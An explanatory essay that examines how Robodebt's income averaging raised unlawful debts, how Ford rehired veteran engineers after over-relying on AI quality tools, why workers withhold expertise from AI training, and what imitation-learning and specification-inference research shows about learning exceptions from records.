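DHS tried the new procedure by hand before automating it. From July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 mismatches under the rules planned for the software. Glenn points out two differences from the automated scheme, which made this a weaker test. Everyone who responded spoke to an officer, who could listen to their explanation, tell them what was needed and enter the figures. The cases were also generally riskier than those that came later, so more of these people probably owed money.

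DHS got one clear warning from its pilots in 2015, when only about 40% of people made contact. It could therefore expect the software to average the incomes of most of the rest. The Royal Commission found that DHS went ahead without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual stage, and without testing the online screens on the public. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging, which had been the officers' last resort, to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

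### Exceptions became the recipient's job

Glenn describes several people whose debts DHS recalculated after they complained or sent in more information:

| Person | First debt | After review | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,874.53 | $0 | Tax records showed a full year in a job she had left in November |
| Ms C | $4,386.09 | $507.55 | She didn't know how to correct the fortnightly figures |
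| Mr S | $3,777.43 | $0 | He confirmed a yearly total that was correct |
| Ms G | $2,914.20 | $610.07 | DHS sent its letters to an online account she used only for health insurance |
| Ms D | $2,203.24 | $332.21 | She had payslips but couldn't work out how to enter them |
| Ms B | $1,441.64 | $267.51 | DHS wrote to her parents' address, where she no longer lived |

The six debts fell from about $20,600 to $1,700. Glenn chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they aren't typical. Four of the six people still owed something, so the mismatches did lead to some real overpayments.

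Ms H said that when she first claimed benefit, she told Centrelink she had left the job. Searching her file and phoning her employer might have settled the matter, but when she asked DHS to contact the employer, staff told her that this was her responsibility. An officer did review her case but wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, so human review was useful only if the reviewer looked for the missing fact.

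Many people couldn't produce the evidence. DHS was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. DHS staff also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Irregular earnings were common among people on benefit. barnoldlaw (2022), which reproduces part of a parliamentary committee's report, quotes a care worker with three rates of pay who "never knew when we would be working". The rule worked best for people with steady wages, who are less likely to need benefit for part of the year.

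### Why a 20% figure looked reassuring

About 20% of the people DHS contacted turned out to have no debt. Some critics called this an error rate, but Glenn rejected the label because officers had found no debt in a similar share of cases under the old process.

But the two figures measured different things. Under the old process, an officer investigated before DHS raised a debt, while under Robodebt a person usually had to come forward and prove she owed nothing. Suppose DHS writes to 1,000 people, of whom 500 owe nothing. If 40% of those 500 reply and prove it, DHS records 200 people, or 20%, without a debt, and the other 300 appear to owe money. Because the new cases were less risky than the old ones, DHS should have worried that the share of people without a debt hadn't risen.

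Glenn recommended that DHS check a large sample of debts, including those of people who hadn't replied. But he concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", a standard that Anna's $6,110 debt would also meet.

Complaint figures were just as misleading. DHS counted fewer than one complaint for every 100 letters it sent. Glenn thought the rate might be low because DHS corrected many debts on request without recording a complaint.

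### What happened to the warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had identified the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, one of its policy officers wrote that averaging wasn't consistent with the law and that the resulting debts could be wrong. In December, a lawyer there advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation. Two of the department's officials later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they hadn't let DHS know.

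DHS staff thought the law allowed averaging and only policy prevented it. One of them, Tenille Collins, recalled a consensus in talks with DHS's lawyers that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. In other words, DHS expected the public to find the exceptions. Collins herself had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

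In February 2015, DHS told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet a month later didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled officials at the policy department while they were preparing the Cabinet version.

Frontline staff objected as well. In Riotact (2023), a former Centrelink employee recalls that colleagues considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one". SBS reports that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that people at DHS often saw criticism as a delay to government policy. AAP reports that some officials told the inquiry they had behaved ethically because they had followed the rules.

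By January 2017, newspapers were full of stories about wrong debts, but the legal advice was still hidden. When the Ombudsman's office asked about it, the policy department first supplied a new opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 opinion and said that DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct their figures, although people had been able to do that all along. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's report concluded that the software's rules met the legal requirements, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

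Appeals didn't expose the flaw either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, cancelled some debts because an average couldn't prove what anyone had earned. DHS recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, later applicants couldn't learn from them.

### The ruling and the repayments

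Two women, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case. But in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that an average couldn't establish a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. Amato's case ended late that year with the court declaring that averaged income wasn't enough to establish a debt.

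The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action, which The New Daily (2023) values at $1.2 billion, a figure that overlaps with the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a further settlement of $475 million.

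In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

### Lost checks or an unlawful rule?

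Staff averaged incomes by hand long before Robodebt, so the flaw predates automation. Those who worked through 100,000 mismatches manually used the same rule, and the Solicitor-General's reasoning applies equally to an officer who averaged a yearly total without evidence of steady earnings. Even with clear letters, a reliable website and helpful phone staff, DHS would still have raised unlawful debts against people who didn't reply.

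The loss of the officers' checks explains much of the scheme's scale. Officers tried to get real pay records before they considered averaging income, which limited the harm the rule could do. Those records were also the evidence the law required, so the checks made debts more accurate and more likely to be lawful. It isn't clear how often officers used averaging before 2015, but they reviewed only about 20,000 files a year. The software had produced almost five times that many averaged debts by January 2017.

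Changing the law would have fixed only one of the two faults. If Parliament had authorised averaging, Anna's debt would have been lawful, but the government would still have billed her for money she needed and was entitled to when she received it.

DHS could have automated the comparison of records, kept the officers' enquiries, and made it a rule never to raise a debt solely because someone had not replied. NHS 111's handlers take more care when an answer is doubtful, but DHS's software treated a missing answer as grounds for a debt. Keeping the enquiries would have greatly reduced the expected saving, because the plan depended on involving as few staff as possible.

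The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends giving frontline staff better ways to provide feedback and publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing the rules would probably have done more to stop Robodebt, since officials already had internal warnings and didn't act on them. In 2018, a tribunal member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, to rule that averaging was unlawful. The article and the ruling led the policy department to seek advice from an outside law firm, whose draft said that DHS couldn't determine benefits this way. The department never had the draft finalised, and the scheme ran for another year.

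## Ford's quality control: relying on written requirements after experienced engineers had left

Unlike DHS, which still employed people who could see what was wrong with averaging when Robodebt began, Ford had lost many of the people who knew what its written design requirements left out. They had retired or moved on before anyone built their knowledge into the company's AI systems. In June 2026, Ford's executives said they had relied too much on the software, and credited about 350 experienced engineers, hired over three years, with helping to fix the quality problems.

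### What the requirements left out

According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had expected good quality from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had". Design requirements are the written conditions a part has to meet, such as the pressure a hose must withstand. Poon also said the company had paid too little attention to engineers who had worked on several generations of vehicles. He said many of them had left before Ford captured what they knew, as Moore (2026) reports in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*.

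Ford has said little about which faults the software missed, so this example is invented. The requirements for a coolant hose cover pressure, temperature and length. A new design meets all three, and the software approves it. But the hose runs close to a metal bracket, which wears through it after two winters of vibration. An engineer who had seen this on an earlier truck would have asked how much space there was between the hose and the bracket. While she worked at Ford, she always asked, so nobody needed to write the question down. After she retired, the design met the same requirements and the fault was missed.

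As at British Gas, Ford lost knowledge because experienced people left, not because it wrote its requirements down. But the written requirements may have made the loss harder to notice, because they still looked complete.

### What the specialists do

Ford (2026) puts the number of veteran engineers at roughly 300, while most news reports use the executives' figure of 350. Many had worked for Ford before, but others came from suppliers, so headlines about "rehired" engineers are only partly right.

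The specialists have no daily production work. They run mandatory weekly design reviews and, before the drawings reach a factory, look for ways a part could fail. They also train younger engineers and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, contrasted this with Ford's earlier "find-and-fix" approach, which caught problems only after they reached the factory floor.

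It isn't clear what the reprogramming involved. The specialists may have written new requirements, corrected the examples the software learns from, or both. Ford hasn't published a comparison of the tools' results before and after the reprogramming.

### Camera inspection and design review

Ford was installing more AI while it hired people to make up for AI's shortcomings. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary smartphones as cameras to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. If a connection looks wrong, the system alerts the operator, who can fix it before the part moves on. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants.

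A camera of this kind checks for a fault that someone at Ford already knew about, such as a loose hose, and it is usually clear whether the fault is present. The work is also repetitive, and people get tired, so a machine may well do it better.

In the invented example, the camera would correctly detect that the hose was properly connected. Only a design reviewer would look for a fault that nobody had listed. Once she found it, Ford could add a minimum gap to the requirements, and software could check every later design for that gap. XCON's developers did much the same when they turned the factory's complaints into new rules.

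Sarah O'Connor notes in The Straits Times that the engineers were there to make the machines better, although many people saw the hiring as a victory of humans over machines. That is fair, but improving the machines was only part of their job. The reviews would still be necessary with better software, because each new vehicle can fail in ways that no earlier one did.

### Better rankings and record recalls

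The main evidence that Ford's quality improved is a survey by the market research company JD Power (2026). The company asked 78,514 people who had bought or leased a new vehicle about problems in the first 90 days, and it also counted repairs that dealers reported. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, the fewest of any mainstream brand, and Nissan came second with 156.

Ford says its score improved by 41 points in a year, which means it had 193 problems per 100 vehicles in 2025. The industry average fell from 192 to 175 over the same period, so Ford went from about average to much better than average, and the industry's 17-point improvement accounts for less than half of Ford's gain. Ford ranked tenth among mainstream brands in 2025. Its announcement gives its 2023 rank as both 15th and 16th.

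Ford's recalls look much worse. Rogelberg reports that they were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. By July 2025, about two years after the hiring began, Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, more than any carmaker had before in a single year. Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) notes that Ford still led the industry in recalls in June 2026.

Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" and expected them to fall, though he couldn't say when. He is right about the delay, since a recall in 2025 may concern a vehicle that engineers designed long before the specialists arrived, so nobody can tell yet whether the reviews prevent serious faults. The 90-day survey can't show this either, because it would miss a hose that wears through after two winters. The survey also counts minor annoyances, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in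 2026.

Warranty costs should respond sooner than recalls, and Ford's fell in 2025, according to the company announcement in Fox 13's *Ford ranks as the top mainstream brand*. That is encouraging, but a one-year drop could have many causes.

The specialists' share of the improvement is also hard to estimate, because Ford made many other changes at the same time. Since 2023 it has put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one organisation and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders there. It has also brought suppliers into design earlier, and it now tests software in hundreds of thousands of simulated situations. Its largest gain in the survey was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), which Ford attributes to better software, so engineers who review hardware may have had little to do with that gain.

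All of this also comes from Ford's own account of its success. Its executives have some reason to prefer an explanation that blames years of expensive faults on too much trust in a new technology. A better test would compare recalls of models the specialists reviewed with recalls of earlier models at the same age.

### Workers who stay but don't share

A company can also fail to learn what its current employees know. Frederick Winslow Taylor expected that workmen would keep better methods secret, and in 2026 several outlets reported that office workers were doing so because of AI. Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise* describes people who fear losing their jobs to the AI agents they are training. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, September 2026) reports that workers were withholding expertise from colleagues.

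Fast Company's figure probably comes from a survey for Adaptavist, a technology consultancy. According to Adaptavist's press release *'Quiet cracking' crisis*, the research company Attest questioned 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany in August 2025. Adaptavist's *Understanding the human cost of digital transformation* reports that 35% were "reluctant to share ideas and information for fear of being replaced by AI". The survey also found that 38% were reluctant to train colleagues in what they considered their personal strengths.

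Press coverage exaggerated Adaptavist's claim. In 2025, Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace* described the 35% as "hoarding their own expertise", and Fast Company's version added that they were training AI agents. But workers who are reluctant to share what they know may still do so, and Adaptavist's wording doesn't mention training an AI.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) provide better evidence of cause and effect in *Labor as Capital* because they ran an experiment. They showed 1,039 full-time American workers a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that companies can train such systems on recordings of employees. The researchers then asked whether the workers would demonstrate their skills on camera, document their work in detail, accept more monitoring, or hand over work-related messages and AI prompts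 from personal accounts.

The workers who had heard about the training scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share. (Adaptavist's figure is also 35%, but it is a share of workers, not a relative increase.) They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

These answers are hypothetical, and real choices gave mixed results. When Cullen and colleagues asked to train an AI on people's answers to the survey itself, the explanation reduced agreement by only about 3%. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports a much larger effect in its summary of the research. With a $10 bonus on offer, 41% of workers who had heard the explanation refused to share past survey data, compared with 25% of the others.

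### Do employers need workers' consent?

O'Connor argues that a company can't collect tacit knowledge by sending people with stopwatches onto the factory floor, because employees have to help train the AI. Experienced workers may therefore have more bargaining power than they expect, and companies whose staff don't trust them will struggle.

One of her examples is weaker than she suggests. She says better prompts didn't work at Bridgewater, but instructions written by its experts produced most of the improvement there. Her wider point still holds, because writing those instructions also required the experts' cooperation.

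A stronger objection is that employers can record much of the work without asking. In *Workers Are Afraid AI Will Take Their Jobs*, Call warns that workplace AI systems can learn from everything employees do on them, often without the employees realising. Fast Company reports that in spring 2026 Meta told thousands of American staff it would record their clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also learned from chats the company already had.

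Recordings work best when the useful knowledge appears in what people do. They contain only the exceptions that came up during recording, and they often omit the reason for a decision. If an engineer notices the bracket beside the hose but says nothing, the recording won't capture what the engineer noticed. Employers may therefore be able to automate routine work without much cooperation from workers but still need their cooperation for unusual cases.

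### What would make sharing worthwhile

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why workers withhold knowledge. In a simplified version, a worker's wage next year is

wage = bargaining share × (value of her work − value of what the AI could produce without her)

Suppose an engineer's work is worth 100 and she can bargain for half of the value she adds. Without AI, she earns 50. If the company trains an AI on her work and the AI can produce 60 without her, her wage falls to 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. If she holds back enough to limit the AI to 20, she earns 40. Withholding raises her wage by 20, so she will do it unless the effort of hiding what she knows outweighs that gain.

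About 70% of the workers who had heard about AI training liked the idea of individually owning their data and being able to sell it, making this the most popular of three policies. In the model, individual ownership removes the reason to withhold data but can still leave workers worse off than if there were no AI. If a colleague knows the same things as the first engineer and sells her data, the company gets an AI worth 60 and the first engineer's wage falls to 20, even if the first engineer refuses to sell. If the workers own the data jointly and bargain as a group, the company can't use one person's data against another, and the first engineer's wage stays at 50.

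The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which could be serious if a few experts know much more than everyone else. Some unions have already negotiated over consent, though. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2023 contract, negotiated by American screen actors, that bars studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without permission.

Other proposals would change the law or the terms of the job. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy ideas. Fast Company advises employers to disclose what they will do with experts' knowledge, make credible commitments about jobs, keep experts on to correct the system and give them a share of the savings.

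There is much less evidence that any of this works. Cullen and colleagues measured which policies people liked, but they didn't test whether workers disclose more exceptions when offered a job guarantee or a bonus, so the case for incentives depends on the model and on common sense.

Ford's specialists have a continuing job auditing designs, much as Fast Company recommends. Those who had already retired or left once may also have had little to fear from software that learned what they knew. Ford may find it harder to get the younger engineers they are training to share what they know, because those engineers have most of their careers ahead of them.

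## Learning the rule from demonstrations: what the record can and cannot show

An employer that records its staff at work, as Meta planned to, must decide what a machine should learn from the recordings. The machine could copy the workers' actions, infer the goal behind them, or infer a rule that separates good work from bad. Researchers have tested these approaches mostly on simulated robots and video games, where they can check the answers. Their results help explain why a machine may learn very little about exceptions from thousands of records of scripted work.

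### Actions, goals and rules

In behavioural cloning, software learns to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation, then does whatever it predicts. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this as the most widely used way to learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. At the shirt company, the software would learn that clerks usually pay when a shirt is unworn and refuse when it isn't.

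Inverse reinforcement learning infers an expert's goal from her actions. It assumes that she is trying to earn a high total score, called a reward, and estimates what raises or lowers that score. For instance, it might infer that a clerk will give up $20 in refunds to avoid one angry customer. The software can then use the inferred goal to choose actions in situations that aren't in the record.

Specification inference looks for the rule in the form of a yes-or-no test that a whole sequence of actions has to pass, such as "the customer never pays for damage that the company or its carrier caused". The test can depend on the order of events, which is hard to express as a score for each moment.

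Inverse constraint learning, a related method, starts with a known reward and looks for the limit the expert respected while pursuing it (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025).

### Five demonstrations on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, tested specification inference on a simulated robot that moves north, south, east or west across a grid. The robot can sense four tile colours: red for lava, blue for water, brown for drying off and yellow for recharging. It was already programmed to reach a yellow tile and never touch a red one. A human operator conveyed the missing third requirement, not to recharge while wet, through five demonstrations.

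The researchers had to supply the candidate rules. They wrote a small grammar that combined the four colours with "and", "if", "always", "at least once" and "since", which produced 930 candidates. The robot could add any of these to the two requirements it already had. One of the odder candidates required the robot to be wet before it entered lava.

The software scored a candidate using two numbers. The first, *p*, is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule. The second, *q*, is the chance that random moves would satisfy it. If *p* is smaller than *q*, the demonstrator did worse than chance and the software rejects the rule. Otherwise, with *n* demonstrations,

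probability of the rule ∝ exp(*n* × *D*)

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

*D* measures how far the demonstrations' success rate is from that of random moves. A rule therefore scores well if the demonstrations nearly always satisfy it and random moves rarely do. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming that the demonstrator satisfies the rule at rate *p* and as little as possible about how she moves otherwise.

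The search took about 95 seconds. The software calculated *q* for only 172 candidates, because it could skip many rules that followed from stricter ones. The winning rule was exactly the missing requirement: if the robot is on yellow and has ever touched blue, it must not have touched blue since it last touched brown.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show how a learned reward can fail. In a version of the grid without water, inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward that led the robot safely to a recharging tile. When they removed one recharging tile, the same reward led the robot through lava. A rule against touching red tiles would still have kept it out of the lava. This was a single example, and they acknowledge that adjusting how much the robot valued later rewards could have prevented the failure.

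### Two candidate rules compared

Suppose there are only two possible rules and five demonstrations (the numbers are invented). Under Rule A, the robot must recharge without touching lava. Rule B adds that it must not recharge while wet. All five demonstrations satisfy both rules.

| | Demonstrations that satisfy it (*p*) | Random moves that satisfy it (*q*) | *n* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 5 of 5 | 10% | 11.5 |
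| Rule B | 5 of 5 | 5% | 15.0 |

When *p* is 1, *D* is ln(1/*q*). Rule B is therefore (0.10 ÷ 0.05)⁵ = 32 times as probable as rule A. If the operator cared only about lava, she would have had about an even chance of staying dry in each demonstration and a 1-in-32 chance of staying dry in all five.

Suppose that she recharged while wet in one demonstration. For rule B, *p* falls to 0.8 and *n* × *D* falls to 9.5, which makes rule A about seven times as probable as rule B. With so few demonstrations, one slip can change the answer, and the software can't tell a slip from a deliberate exception.

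The method also gives the highest score to the strictest rule that all the demonstrations satisfy, so it can turn a coincidence into a requirement. If the operator had used the same recharging tile every time, a rule requiring that tile would have scored higher than rule B. The researchers avoided this only because their candidate rules mentioned colours and not positions.

Later work searched more efficiently. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaced a calculation whose running time grew exponentially with the length of a demonstration with one whose running time grew much more slowly. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) could search far larger sets of rules, but still built them from a small number of features that people had defined in advance. The soybean researchers likewise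 had to choose 41 facts before a program could learn from them. If a refund form doesn't record when the damage happened, no method of this kind can infer a rule about damage in transit.

### Why copied actions go wrong

Behavioural cloning doesn't need a list of candidate rules, but it can fail as soon as the software reaches an unfamiliar situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that an expert's record contains only the situations that her own good decisions led to. In what researchers call compounding error, the software makes a mistake and may then reach a situation she never faced, where it is more likely to make another.

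Suppose the software has a probability *ε* of making a mistake at each step in situations like those in the record, and the task has *T* steps. The total extra cost of copying, if a wrong step costs at most 1, can be as high as

*T*²*ε*

For a refund conversation with 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 20² × 0.01 = 4. The square arises because the first mistake could come at any of the 20 steps, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. A rough count gives an average of about two wrong steps per conversation, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

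Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the software on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the software do the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

If the trained software has an error rate of *ε* in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can correct the mistake at once, *u* is about 1 and the limit for the refund conversation falls from 4 to 0.2. If the mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is no better than before.

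One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. Adding more laps by a human expert didn't help software that only copied the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Software that copied it often got stuck right against obstacles, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations.

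### How far the old error limits still hold

Foster and colleagues later proved that the worst case is avoidable. Errors need only grow in proportion to the length of the task if training heavily penalises the software for assigning a low probability to the expert's actual choice. Their proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the software can represent her behaviour. Under those assumptions, they found that asking the expert extra questions offers no general advantage, though they think it probably helps in practice.

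The second assumption is doubtful for many jobs. If a clerk decides partly from a caller's tone of voice and the record contains only typed notes, software trained on the notes can't reproduce her decisions, however well it learns.

Errors can grow much faster when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system is stable and the expert is consistent. But it finds that simple copying works well if the demonstrations are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends collecting more exploratory demonstrations.

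These proofs are about physical control, so they apply to office work only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because a script is meant to make everyone do the work the same way.

DAgger also helps current language models. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix software bugs by imitating a larger teacher model. Each small model alternated with the teacher at random, acting more often as training went on. The teacher supplied the right action at every turn.

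| Student model | Bugs fixed after copying only | Bugs fixed after DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.4% | 29.8% |

They also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With copying alone, the gap shrank at first but widened again later in training, while with DAgger it stayed small. However, this teacher was a program that could answer at every turn of every task, and few offices could spare an expert to do that.

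Another limitation of DAgger, which matters more for exceptions, is that it collects the expert's answers only for situations the software runs into. A refund program encounters a torn shirt only when a customer happens to receive one, so DAgger could run for months without collecting an answer for that case.

### Copying the wrong cue

Software can also predict an expert's actions correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Software trained on video that includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Its predictions match the record almost perfectly, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

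In one group's tests in a realistic driving game, software given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than software without it. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the group's measure of distance) and needed more than twice as many interventions. Choosing between the two based on how well they predicted recorded demonstrations would therefore have meant choosing the worse driver.

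An office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose clerks add the note "photo received" only after they have decided to refund a damaged shirt. Software trained on the finished files might learn to approve a refund whenever a file contains the note. It would do very well on past cases but refuse every new claim, because no clerk would have added the note yet.

De Haan and colleagues propose training versions of the software that rely on different possible cues, finding the situations where the versions disagree most, and asking the expert about those. In the refund office, someone could show a clerk a torn shirt without the note and an undamaged one with it. In their experiments, the method took far fewer questions than DAgger. Another option is to run the different versions and compare their results, but that is a bad idea if a failed trial would harm someone.

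### Inferring what is forbidden

Demonstrations of good work rarely show what the expert must not do. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer these prohibitions from the opportunities an expert passes up. Suppose a delivery driver always goes the long way round a particular street. If she wants to arrive quickly and knows the area, something probably stops her from using that street.

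Their software first learns from the demonstrations how the system responds to each action. It then looks for small changes to the demonstrated behaviour that would have earned a higher reward, and treats them as evidence of what the unknown limit forbids. In simulated robot tasks, this recovered the limits better than earlier methods, some of which need examples of unsafe behaviour. The main version assumes that the researchers know the reward and that no small change within the rules would have earned the expert more of it.

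The assumption causes trouble when the expert is following a script. A clerk who refuses a refund for a torn shirt passes up an easy way to satisfy the customer. The method would correctly infer that something forbids the refund, but it couldn't distinguish a refund that would be wrong from one that the script merely failed to allow.

The records themselves may also be wrong. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, learn rules about the order of events from examples of good and bad behaviour, some of them corrupted by faulty sensors. Their software searches for the shortest rule that fits nearly every record, allowing up to a set number of entries in each record to be changed. The rules it found were closer to the true ones than those found by methods that treated the records as correct.

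It requires a limit on how many entries are wrong. That may be reasonable for a sensor, but it is less so for an office where staff alter records on purpose, as some did at British Gas and NHS Direct, because they may alter many entries and have a reason for each one.

### How many records would show an exception

Suppose that one refund request in 200 is an exception. As with XCON's test orders, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records contain none is (1 − 1/200)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the office needs

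*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

or about 600 records. A handy approximation is to divide three by the share of exceptions.

If a script removes nine in ten exceptions from the record, only one case in 2,000 is a visible exception, and the office needs about 6,000 records. If the script removes all of them, no number of records is enough.

| | Visible exceptions | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| No script | 1 in 200 | about 600 |
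| Script hides nine in ten | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Script hides all | none | no number is enough |

These figures are for seeing one exception of any kind. If there are ten equally common kinds, the office needs about 6,000 records without the script, or 60,000 with it, for the same chance of seeing a particular kind. A single example also isn't much to learn from, as the method's reaction to one slip on the grid shows.

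Records of scripted work are censored, in a looser sense than statisticians use the word, because they show only part of what happened. Call recordings at British Gas would have missed the agents' "pending" files, and the council's forms and NHS Direct's records made some exceptions look like routine cases.

A disguised exception is worse for training than a missing one, because software would learn a false connection between the facts and the decision.

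Organisations may lose more exceptions when they clean their data, because someone who wants good examples will discard cases that ended badly, and awkward cases are more likely to end badly. According to *LLM4Cov* (2026), Lan et al. found that discarding an agent's failed attempts leaves too many easy cases in the training data, and that including parts of those attempts improves the agent.

### When the record shows the script and not the worker

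Even a visible exception may reveal nothing about what the worker knows. Suppose there are two kinds of clerk. One thinks that customers should never get a refund for a torn shirt, and the other thinks they should if it arrived torn. When the script requires a refusal and managers enforce it, both refuse. The probability of a refusal is 1 for either kind of clerk, so the evidence in favour of one over the other is

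1 ÷ 1 = 1

which means that it favours neither. After 6,000 such refusals, the ratio is still 1. A program that learns from these records will learn the company's script, which the company already has.

If clerks may override the script, a single refund for a torn shirt is much more informative than all the refusals, because only the second kind of clerk would have paid it. But we can draw that inference only if the record shows that the refund was an override.

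The closest test on customer-service records is *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025), in which Salesforce researchers used language models to reconstruct written procedures from two sets of chats. In the first set, people played customers and agents, and the agents were supposed to follow a known procedure but sometimes skipped, merged or reordered steps. In the second, a language model wrote chats that followed the procedure exactly.

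Each reconstructed procedure was tested by having a simulated agent follow it and counting how many of the possible customer situations the agent handled correctly. When GPT-4o reconstructed the procedure using the best method, the agent handled 58.6% of situations if the procedure came from the human chats and 86.5% if it came from the artificial ones. With the original procedure, the agent handled 96.9%.

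This is good evidence that orderly records make a procedure easier to recover. But the test counted an answer as correct when it matched the original procedure. If an agent had departed from the procedure to help an unusual customer, recovering what she did would not have raised the score.

Selecting chats in a way that improves the average procedure may also remove exceptions. For three of the four models Choubey and colleagues tested, learning from chats close to the typical pattern for each kind of request worked best. Varied chats worked worse because they brought in agents' mistakes along with real differences between customers. Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that language models have trouble telling the two apart.

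The reconstructed procedures also lost some of the originals' flexibility. Where the original let an agent ask for either a full name or an account ID, models typically kept only one option, so a customer who couldn't supply that detail would be stuck.

### What a known procedure adds

Scripting can also make learning from demonstrations easier, because a known procedure narrows the search. The robot on the grid already had two requirements, so the software only had to find a third.

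Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, tested this idea more directly with a similar robot. They gave a language model a written description of the task and two demonstrations. In some trials, they replaced the rule about drying off with the word "unknown". One demonstration was especially informative because, after wind blew it off course, the robot took a detour that made sense only if it had to dry off before recharging.

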